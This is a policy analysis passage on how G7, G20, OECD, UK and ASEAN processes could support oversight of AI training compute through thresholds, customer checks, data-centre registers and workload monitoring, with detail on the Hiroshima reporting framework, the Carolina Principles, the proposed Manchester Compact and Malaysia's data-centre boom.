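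*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 organisations had filed reports by late November 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. These differences made the reports hard to compare. By May 2026 the total had reached 25. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had filed, but Meta and xAI had not.

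On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced the form with version 2.0, which has more tick boxes and is meant to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Fifty-seven organisations had pledged to use it, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Google and Anthropic were not on the OECD's published list. By 2 October the OECD had published 31 reports under the new version, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

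Signing up more small firms may help spread good practice, but it adds almost nothing to compute oversight. Only a handful of companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and a scheme that covered only those companies would help an overseer more than one with hundreds of schools and start-ups.

Japan also launched a Friends Group of other governments in May 2024, which had 69 states and the EU as members by August 2026. Members endorse the spirit of the process but take on no legal duties. The group gives the G7 a ready audience, much larger than its own membership, for any compute rule it adopts. But companies write the reports, and 春夏冬 points out that adding governments to the group does not by itself produce more reports.

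### What the OECD asks companies

The current form, the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. None is about how much compute went into training a model, where a company's data centres are, or what checks it makes on customers who rent chips. Version 1.0, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, left out the same subjects.

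Three items come close to covering compute. Question 1A is about the thresholds at which a company considers a severe risk unreasonable, but its examples are thresholds of capability or harm rather than compute. In question 11.B, a company can tick a box to show that it restricts physical access to servers and AI chips. Question 29, on research and investment, has a box for environmental considerations, with computational efficiency as one example.

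Compute providers are nearly absent from the form. A respondent can identify itself as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, so a company that only runs data centres would have to tick "Other". Developers can state that they have handed certain security duties to "infrastructure providers" by contract, but the form has no section for those providers to explain what they do to fulfil those duties.

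The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires OECD staff to confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied links that work, but not to verify the answers themselves. A developer that reported a run of 3 × 10^26 operations as 3 × 10^25 would pass these checks. If someone else exposed the error, the OECD could remove the developer from its website, which is the heaviest penalty in the scheme.

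### What each tool would need

The OECD could add a question to the form, G7 ministers could give the OECD or another body a new task, or each government could pass a law. No G7 text assigns the four oversight tools to these routes, so the assignments in the table are an inference from how the process works.

| Tool | A new question could obtain | A ministerial mandate could add | National law would have to provide |
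|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A yearly statement of which models exceeded a given number of operations | A common number and a common way to count | A duty to notify an authority promptly |
| Know-your-customer check | A description of a provider's checks | A minimum standard, and a place for compute providers in the code | A duty to check, and permission to share customers' data |
| Registers | A list of a company's large sites | A confidential channel for locations and capacity | A duty on every owner and chip seller |
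| Workload check | A statement of whether a provider monitors large jobs | Joint tests of methods for classifying jobs | Access to records, and inspections |

The OECD can add questions to the form quickly. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. By late May the form had a question about usage statistics and a box for multilingual testing. But companies had accepted those commitments before the OECD asked about them. Few companies would volunteer their training compute as readily, because competitors can learn something from it about how a model was built.

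The OECD could also have asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon, three of the biggest compute providers, about their customer checks, since all three had filed under version 1.0. Their answers would at least have shown whether they make the same checks.

Such questions can collect only limited information, because the OECD publishes every report in full online and no company will publish a detailed map of its most valuable sites. The rules let the OECD request further information and keep it private. That information is meant to support a company's report, so a standing register of data centres would need clearer authority from ministers.

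The form cannot substitute for a legal threshold because companies renew their reports only once a year. The 14,000-chip site in the earlier example could finish 17 runs of 10^25 operations between reports. EU law, by contrast, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission.

Ministers can also get technical work done without a treaty. They received the reporting framework 11 months after asking for it. In mid-May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of components that helps users find weaknesses quickly. Germany and Italy had negotiated it. Writing a common template for reporting a training run would be a similar task, and the EU and the three US states with threshold laws could each choose to adopt it.

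Know-your-customer checks need legislation sooner than a compute threshold does. A compute provider can refuse a suspicious customer under its own contract terms, but it cannot safely share that customer's details with a competitor or a foreign government unless privacy law allows it. Without that sharing, a developer can still split a training run among several providers.

### Measuring national compute

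The OECD's automated census of cloud regions already gathers some of the information a register would contain. In New Delhi in February, ministers on the council of GPAI, which works through the OECD, named "new live data on AI compute capacity" among their priorities (GPAI, 2026).

They were interested in better evidence for policy, and the data suit that purpose better than oversight. The census doesn't include chip numbers, so an overseer could not use it to tell a site with 300 chips from one with 14,000.

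G7 ministers could ask the main providers to tell the OECD in confidence how much computing capacity they have in each country, and the OECD could publish national totals. This would need no law if the companies agreed. A government could then compare its national total with the data centres it knew about and look for whatever was missing, though the total would not reveal what anyone was training.

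### What ministers and leaders agreed in 2026

When the G7 (2026) digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, they commended the revised reporting framework and planned talks on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. They welcomed further work by a contact group on semiconductors and a competition summit that would examine computing power. They also backed efforts to expand computing in Africa through an "AI Hub" that Italy had started. They set no limit or reporting duty for large training runs.

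The ministers came closest to measurement when they discussed energy. They acknowledged that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids and supported voluntary sharing of good practice, including ways to measure the energy AI models use. An overseer could also use data centres' electricity records, but the ministers were concerned with efficiency and did not ask any site to report.

Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that American reservations weakened the G7's text on data-centre sustainability. Anne Le Henanff, the French minister, said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise and robust action from the US, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). She counted it as a success that Washington had agreed the subject needed discussion. A duty to report the location and capacity of data centres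 would be a considerably larger commitment.

In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), leaders meeting in Évian from 15 to 17 June asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share information about frontier models. The statement does not mention data centres or training runs. By October the finance ministers had agreed to hold exercises simulating AI cyberattacks, according to The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. A request from leaders can lead to an agreement within four months, at least when every member fears the same kind of attack.

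According to Euronews (2026), the recent withdrawal of Anthropic's two models weighed on the leaders' talks about AI. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies outside the US access to advanced American models. This resembles the club approach, except that the benefit is access to models instead of chips. Washington could in principle admit only states that oversee compute. However, the scheme's stated purpose was to strengthen cyber defences, and a month later Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) still described it only as a reported initiative.

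Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis proposed a wider, US-led alliance to set rules for AI at a lunch with the leaders, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an organisation for AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

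The digital ministers discussed AI safety again on 20 October, in an online meeting that the US attended. 春夏冬 describes a statement by the French chair that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the possible loss of control over AI. The ministers discussed steps developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also considered creating a high-level group to connect the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but made no decision. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* adds that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks.

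The reference to every stage of development gives supporters of compute oversight a basis for their case, since a developer can estimate how many operations training will take before there is a model to test. But a chair's statement does not bind the other members, and the US, which has rejected global governance of AI, takes over the presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in the agenda. Adding a question to a form that American ministers have already commended would stand a better chance than creating a new organisation.

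### A compute consortium

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed just such an organisation for Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. In CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the G7 would help to found an International Compute Governance Consortium, which any country could join and help to run. It would have two main functions:

- **A global compute registry.** Owners of large clusters in member states would report where each one is, how powerful it is and whether they transfer any of it. They would also verify the identity of users and report what the users mean to do. The registry would publish a yearly estimate of the world's compute.
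- **An impact assessment.** The consortium would study the economic, social and environmental effects of how countries and companies use compute. It would set thresholds for high-risk training and revise them regularly.

CFG finds a basis for this in the Hiroshima principles, which cover risks across an AI system's whole life cycle. CFG suggests the G20 as a partner, partly because the G20's AI principles have a similar scope and its members include China and India.

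The plan includes a threshold, customer checks and a register, and it would correct the G7's narrow membership. But it relies on cluster owners' own reports about the jobs their customers run. CFG doesn't specify how large a cluster must be, who would check the reports or what would happen to an owner that lied. The plan also gives governments little reason to join, because states with many data centres would have to hand over information about them, and states with none would receive the results without giving anything up.

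The consortium's openness to all countries raises the same problem as sharing a register through the G20. If China joined, the consortium might have to withhold entries on American sites from one of its own members, but without China the registry would have a large gap.

CFG pointed to the register in Biden's 2023 order as a precedent. That order has since been revoked, so the US would need a new legal basis to require its companies to report anything. The yearly estimate could survive most easily, because the OECD could produce it from confidential figures without founding a consortium.

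### Common purchasing rules and pooled compute

Bioni, Pigatto and eight colleagues made a different set of proposals for the 2026 summit through Think7 (T7), the network of think tanks that advises the G7. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* proposes that G7 governments adopt common guidelines for buying AI. Every system they buy would have to meet a minimum standard of transparency, be open to audit, work with other systems and let customers move their data elsewhere.

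None of those requirements concerns compute, but governments could add some that do. They could buy only from developers that disclose their models' training compute and file a Hiroshima report, and could require those developers to use compute providers that check their customers. A government can often set purchasing terms more easily than it can regulate a whole industry. These terms would also add a commercial penalty to the reporting framework, since a company removed from the OECD's list could lose government contracts.

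Purchasing rules would reach only companies that want to sell to governments, so they would not affect a developer training a dangerous model for its own use. The rules would also be hard to enforce against a supplier that a government cannot replace, and Bioni and colleagues themselves complain that G7 members depend on very few suppliers. At their May meeting, the ministers recognised that purchasing guidelines can speed up the adoption of AI, but did not agree on a common set.

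Bioni and colleagues also propose peer review for the Hiroshima process, but do not explain whether the reviewers would examine companies or governments. Peer review could address the OECD's failure to check what companies write in their reports, and the FATF, which the G7 founded, already reviews its members in a similar way. Companies may resist. Bogen and colleagues recount that participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers suggested scoring the first reports.

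The most expensive proposal is a partnership in which like-minded countries would pool compute, data and staff to develop advanced models together, though the US has the least need to join. It would begin with a shared cluster for public-interest research, for which Bioni and colleagues give no size or budget. At the price Microsoft paid, the 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example of a 10^26-operation training run would alone cost about $1.3 billion. The members would also have to agree on where to put the cluster and whose researchers use it first.

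A shared cluster would let its owners oversee only their own training runs, so they would be regulating themselves. It could still be useful for testing workload checks under more realistic conditions. The governments could record what each job was, ask some users to disguise theirs, and measure how often the classifiers misidentify a job.

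## What the G20 has agreed on AI and could take up next

China, India and Brazil are not in the G7, so a compute rule meant to cover them would have to come from the G20 or a larger body. G20 members have written about AI in their joint texts since 2016. The latest texts, from September 2026, set no rule on compute but leave more room for one than press reports suggest. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the US in December 2026, wants an agreement on AI safety by November 2027.

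### From Osaka to Johannesburg

In Osaka in 2019, leaders committed to the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text drawn from the OECD's. The G20 Research Group (2024), based at the University of Toronto, lists the principles' five headings as inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. None of them is about compute. Transparency in the OECD's sense mainly means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results, which would not tell a government who is planning a large training run.

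Later presidencies added new subjects, including workers' rights and AI's environmental impact under Italy in 2021 and biased hiring software under Brazil in 2024. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their discussions of AI governance never used the language of a race or rivalry. Turobov concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept AI separate from its members' other disputes. However, this evidence consists only of wording, and governments give up little by signing cooperative statements that don't oblige them to do anything.

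The declaration G20 leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 treats AI mainly as a means of development. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes the declaration's main themes as "human-centered" AI, trustworthy data governance and help for countries with little digital infrastructure. These themes are closer to the concerns of IT for Change than to those of Heim and colleagues.

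The US did not attend the Johannesburg summit and declined to join the declaration, which the others adopted anyway. So the G20 can produce a text on AI without US support. But a text on compute would lose most of its value without that support, because most of the world's AI compute is in the US.

### What the Carolina Principles leave open

None of the 24 points in the Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill on 2 September 2026, is about whether to create a regulator, although Business Standard reported that the principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". The points are grouped under research, commercialisation and adoption. They refer only to "emerging technologies" and never mention AI, compute, chips or data centres.

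The press interpretation probably comes from the US demand that there be no new oversight bodies, which Stan reported on 1 September, before the text came out. Either other governments resisted the demand or the US never put it into the draft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) summarises the Principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen commercialisation and enable trusted adoption. The summary does not mention regulators.

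In the two points closest to the reported wording, ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", and to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". The second point allows new rules that fill a gap in existing law. A rule on large training runs would qualify in most countries, because training does not fall within any one sector. A government could also satisfy even the stricter version in the press by giving the job to an existing regulator, as the US did when it had its export control agency require customer checks.

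In a longer ministerial statement issued the same day, the G20 (2026) left out the word "adequately", so that new regulation should focus on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". Suppose a country's export law already covers some large AI data centres but gives the government no information about what they train. Under the Principles, that country could call its law inadequate and add a reporting duty. Under the statement, an opponent could reply that a framework already exists. Neither text is binding, so the difference matters only in later talks, where negotiators do quote earlier texts at each other.

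The points on standards are useful for compute oversight. Ministers want "performance-based and outcome-oriented" standards, which set a required result and let companies choose how to reach it. A compute threshold fits this approach badly because it measures an input. A standard for workload checks could fit well, for example by requiring providers to recognise a certain share of large training runs while letting them choose whether to use power data, network traffic or billing records. A standard for customer checks could likewise require providers to find out who ultimately owns a customer without prescribing which documents they must use.

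In the statement, ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI". An agreed way to count training operations would fit that aim, and the EU and the American states could both use it without changing their thresholds. But under the same pillar, ministers also said that standards should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and that consumers will determine through free competition which models suit them best. Consumers can judge the quality of a chatbot, but they have no way of judging whether a developer hid a training run.

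The Principles also support revising rules that technical change has made a poor fit. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is an obvious candidate. Ministers also want governments to consider the downsides of delayed adoption. That is a reason not to make developers wait for permission to train, but hardly a reason to oppose a notification requirement that causes no delay.

Ministers want to share "non-sensitive data on global production capacity" voluntarily so that governments can spot supply chain disruptions early. For chips, this data would show roughly how many advanced chips the world's factories can make in a year. An authority with a chip register could compare that total with the number of chips in its register. However, the data would not show who owns the unregistered chips, and Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not in the G20. The same pillar includes removing regulatory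 impediments to supply chains, which a chip seller could cite against a duty to report each sale.

Unlike the Principles, the statement mentions computing. Ministers listed high-performance computing among the things public services need in order to adopt AI, and suggested that it could help trading partners compare their standards. In both cases they treated it as a resource for governments to use. Neither text contains a request to report, check or limit it.

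The biggest difficulty for a harmonised scheme is a sentence in both texts that says ministers want each member to write its own rules for new technologies and "preserve national sovereignty" over them, though it leaves room for international talks. This is a retreat from the G20's 2023 promise, under India's presidency, to promote cooperation on international governance for AI. Governments could still choose matching thresholds without giving up sovereignty, but a joint body that examined each member's data centres would be much harder to reconcile with it.

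### The Miami summit

Leaders will meet at President Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, so as of 5 December they had agreed nothing there on AI. Business Standard reported in September that they would be asked to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. This should be one of the easier items, since every member has already endorsed the text at ministerial level. Adoption would give the Principles more political weight but would not make them binding.

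The G20 declaration may not cover AI. The US has cut 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI and emerging technologies one of three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. But two delegates told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington wanted to keep immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" in the draft. Their list did not include AI. That was in July, two months before Chapel Hill, so the draft may have changed.

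A dispute over trade could hold up the whole document. The US wants wording that revises the rules of world trade, and other members object that this would legitimise its tariffs, as the Russian news agency Novy Den reported in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (2026). Negotiators have set aside 11 and 12 December for a last round of talks. G20 foreign ministers could not agree a joint text in Atlanta in October, and the US issued a chair's statement in its own name, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. If the Miami summit also ended without a joint text, the September ministerial texts would remain unchanged.

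The US also did not invite Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to Reuters for *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The heads of both institutions have usually attended G20 leaders' summits since they began in 2008, Hindustan Times notes in *US excludes chiefs of IMF, World Bank from upcoming G20 leaders summit*. The United Nations was not invited either, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*. The US says the G20 has become unwieldy, though about a dozen non-member countries are still coming as observers.

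This is a limited setback for the proposal by Heim and colleagues. They wanted the G20 to discuss compute and wanted development banks to reward those who took part, which is easier to arrange when the banks attend. But the World Bank takes its instructions from the governments that own it, and the US remains its largest shareholder whether or not Banga comes to Miami.

Britain has privately indicated that it will invite both heads to its own summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. An official familiar with the plans told Reuters that Britain's priorities would probably include debt, private investment and more effective development banks, but did not connect any of these with AI. Still, the 2027 agenda may contain both halves of what Heim and colleagues proposed, and a government could ask for them to be combined.

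### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would make AI central to the presidency. On 30 November he named and outlined the plan before a parliamentary committee. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models in Britain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute's directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

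He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
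4. **Benefit.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention compute and refers to data centres only once, in connection with a British cybersecurity bill. The bill will bring data centres under its rules and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A regulator will need to know which data centres exist to enforce this, so Britain may end up with a partial register of them for reasons unrelated to AI training.

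AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, but apparently had not done so by 5 December. The standards are the first stage of the British plan, according to a Politico analysis retold by the Greek news site enikos.gr. Many are already under discussion or in development, and AI companies could largely police their own compliance. The second stage would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which officials expect the US, China or both to resist. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years.

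Self-policing is hard to reconcile with the third principle. If companies both apply a standard and decide whether they have met it, the result is close to the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which nobody checks the answers. Britain could start with self-policing to get a text agreed and add outside checks later, but those checks matter most and would need a second round of consent.

The timetable is also tight. Burnham told the committee that waiting until November 2027 to agree guardrails would be too late. Yet Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects only something very general in Miami. In his experience, leaders' personal negotiators settle what a summit will try to agree when they meet in December or January and again in March. Anyone who wants compute in the Compact therefore has until about March to get it onto the agenda.

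Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN that the G20 formed small working groups to agree principles, which each country then carried out at home. He wants global principles and standards that guarantee "transparency and access", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is encouraging on speed, because those groups reported in under five months, but less so on politics. In April 2009 G20 leaders also founded the Financial Stability Board, an international body to monitor the financial system, and Washington now opposes creating a new international body.

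### Washington and Beijing

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. He has also called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", though Burnham points out that Trump accepts some of the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain's best argument in Washington may be the Carolina Principles, which the US wrote and which favour international standards. AISI's proposals could be put forward as such standards.

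"Access" will be harder. If Burnham means that AISI and similar institutes should be able to test models before release, he needs American developers to be free to share them. It is unclear whether they are, because the US government has not published its own testing framework.

Beijing has different reasons for suspicion. Just before the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the US of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. A Compact that had experts from American or British institutes verify Chinese developers would confirm that suspicion. China would more easily accept verification by each country's own experts, but other governments would have little reason to believe the results. More generally, the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* lists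 Chinese objections among the obstacles that have blocked G20 agreements this year.

Part of the trouble is that neither government knows what Britain is asking for, as a Labour MP told Politico. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles need a lot of work. Burnham's team reportedly drafted them over the weekend before the hearing.

Some people close to the talks in London would settle for something like a "coalition of the willing", and one said success could be a victory for middle powers. Such a group could agree on more than the whole G20. It would have the same weakness as the Johannesburg declaration, because the countries most likely to join host few of the largest training runs. Canada, Japan and Britain could still require reports from developers who sell to their citizens, much as the EU does now.

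### Compute tools for the Compact

Compute oversight could fill some of the gaps in the second and third principles. Britain has not proposed any of these tools, so the connections below are inferences.

For transparency, the Compact needs a way to identify which developers must be open with governments, and a compute threshold is the most readily available option. The EU and three American states already use one to decide who must report serious incidents, and developers can tell before training starts whether they will cross it. If the Compact specified a number, members would probably disagree over whether to set it at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They could instead agree that each member will set and publish its own threshold, which would respect the sentence about sovereignty.

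Independent verification needs evidence from someone other than the developer. Suppose a company reports a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations when the actual run was ten times larger. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the reported run would take about 21 million chip-hours and the actual run about 208 million. A compute provider's billing records would show the difference. The company could claim that it spent the other 187 million hours serving users, so an expert would need a workload check to tell training from inference. If the company owned its data centres, there would be no outside compute provider, but the electricity supplier's meter would show roughly 300 gigawatt-hours rather than the 30 expected for the reported run. The expert would need a register of sites to know which meters to read.

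The third principle is about whether the developer has managed its risks well, which none of this would establish. To judge that, an expert has to test the model and read the company's safety records. Compute data can show that the company has declared all its runs honestly, which an evaluator needs to know before trusting the rest of the file.

Know-your-customer checks fit better under the fourth principle. Of the four tools, only these checks could stop a criminal group from renting a large cluster, but they would not stop a group from renting access to someone else's finished model.

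Compute thresholds have a limit that matters for the first principle and for Burnham's worry about self-improving AI. An AI system that does research might run a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each. Together they would use 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold, but no single run would reach even the EU's. Unless all the experiments went into the same model, the developer might have nothing to report. A register of large data centres would at least show how much computing power the company had, and workload data might show that most of it was going into experiments. For this risk, a duty based on a company's total compute over a year would probably work better than one based on a single model. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar, licensing companies as well as models, but the EU and the American states count compute model by model.

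## ASEAN, the Indo-Pacific bodies and the African Union

Malaysia had 55 working data centres in November 2026 and had approved 62 more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). But Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have no seats in the G20, and every African government except South Africa's is permanently represented there only through the African Union. Heim and colleagues hoped that regional bodies would build support for common rules among countries without their own seats. None of these bodies has yet adopted a rule on compute. The main controls on AI chips in Southeast Asia come from Malaysia and the US, which each acted unilaterally.

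### How these bodies make AI policy

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents on AI that APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 issued between 2015 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to sort the texts by theme, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes connect. The African Union issued the most documents (99), followed by ASEAN (85), APEC (72) and the G20 (71).

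All four bodies had the same ten priorities, including skills, jobs, gender equality, climate policy and the digital economy. Neither compute nor the safety of the most advanced models was among them.

The three regional bodies usually start from a problem their members already have, while the G20 starts from principles. ASEAN, for example, has worked on how AI affects its 117 million informal workers. Compute oversight addresses a danger that few of these governments have faced, and it applies to data centres that most of them do not host. They would probably find compute oversight easier to discuss as a way to stop chip smuggling or plan for the electricity that data centres need.

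Turobov and colleagues also argue that countries can cooperate without identical laws, because different rules can achieve the same result. To reduce bias in AI systems, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union promises data sets that better reflect African cultures. This approach suits know-your-customer checks, since one country could require company documents and another a national digital identity, provided that both find out who owns the customer. The approach suits compute thresholds less well. If a duty depends on where training takes place, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations can avoid a threshold of 10^25 by moving the run to a neighbouring country with a threshold of 10^26.

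Enforcement is a harder problem. According to Turobov and colleagues, these bodies get rules carried out through training and support from other members rather than penalties. Support would help a regulator with too few engineers, but it would do little about a data-centre owner who profits from hiding a customer. The study is also based on what the bodies wrote. It describes ASEAN as "mandating" safeguards for fairness, although ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary.

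### ASEAN's guides and its digital agreement

ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added a guide to generative AI in January 2025. Both contain advice for companies and governments on matters such as transparency, human oversight and testing, and neither sets a compute threshold. In October 2025 ASEAN leaders agreed in Kuala Lumpur to establish an AI safety network through which members can share research and expertise. The network cannot order companies to do anything, but it could help with workload checks, for example by running trials in which data centre operators in Malaysia and Singapore try to recognise disguised training jobs.

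The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) has more legal weight. ASEAN ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiating it since September 2023. It is the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It should enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. The 11 members still have to ratify and implement it, according to VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*.

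ASEAN's (2026) summary of the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) lists AI as an example of an emerging technology, alongside subjects such as electronic payments, data governance and competition policy. The first projects will probably concern payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. DEFA is therefore mainly a trade agreement, but several of its parts could support compute oversight.

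Digital identities are the most promising. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that they would help businesses verify whom they are trading with. A compute provider in Malaysia could use the same system to confirm that a Thai customer is a registered company. The provider would still have to find out who ultimately owns that company, and customers from outside ASEAN might not have a digital identity of this kind.

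DEFA's rules on moving data across borders could also let providers in different countries compare their records, which they must do to notice when a customer splits a training run between them. But the agreement permits exceptions, and Gan gave privacy law, business confidentiality and national security as examples of members' concerns, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*. Those three cover almost everything in a provider's file on a large AI customer, so a government that did not want to share the file would easily find a reason to refuse.

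The agreement also protects source code. In other trade agreements, such clauses usually stop a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in its market, often with an exception for investigations. A regulator could check workloads through billing records or electricity use without seeing the code, but examining how a developer trained a model might conflict with the clause, depending on its exceptions.

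ASEAN's need for consensus is less of an obstacle here than usual, because countries that are ready can start a project under DEFA and the others can join later. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could agree on a common customer check without waiting for Laos or Myanmar, which have far less reason to want one. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and could put this on the agenda, though its stated priorities are closer economic integration and more cooperation with outside partners.

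The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to $5 billion by 2030 to help implement DEFA, according to The Business Times' *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*.

### What Malaysia hosts

Malaysia's data-centre boom began partly because Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 over their demand for land and electricity. Many developers built instead in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. This supports Heim and colleagues' argument that compute moves when one country restricts it, though the restriction was again a ban.

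Approved investment in Malaysian data centres rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That was 43.9% of all investment Malaysia approved in those six months. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

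Much of this capacity runs ordinary services such as social media and online shopping. If just a tenth of it, 140 megawatts, powers AI chips, that is 100,000 chips on the assumptions used earlier for the 20-megawatt site. Together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. So Malaysia may already be able to host a run above the American states' threshold, if one customer could rent most of those chips and connect them well enough.

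The Business Times reports that electricity suppliers have secured power for a further 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres, which is nearly nine times the present capacity. Some of these data centres will never be built, and the US rules of November 2026 make this more likely for projects with Chinese customers. Bankers told The Straits Times that lenders had paused about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres. The bankers expected delays of up to six months, and one said that no lender will deal with a company once the US starts to investigate it. American export rules can therefore affect a project through its bank before any Malaysian official has acted.

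The damage to the wider economy is likely to be modest. The Malaysian bank CIMB, cited in the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. CIMB still thinks Malaysia has more to lose than any of its neighbours.

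Malaysia also has reasons to avoid taking sides. The US was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Turobov and colleagues found that ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once, so that no single power dominates. A rule that applied to every large customer would fit that policy better than one aimed at Chinese companies.

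### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that American AI chips leaving the country or passing through it would need a permit. The rule took effect the same day because the ministry used a 2010 law and did not need a new one from Parliament. It followed pressure from the US government, which wanted to stop chips from reaching China, and did not depend on any ASEAN decision.

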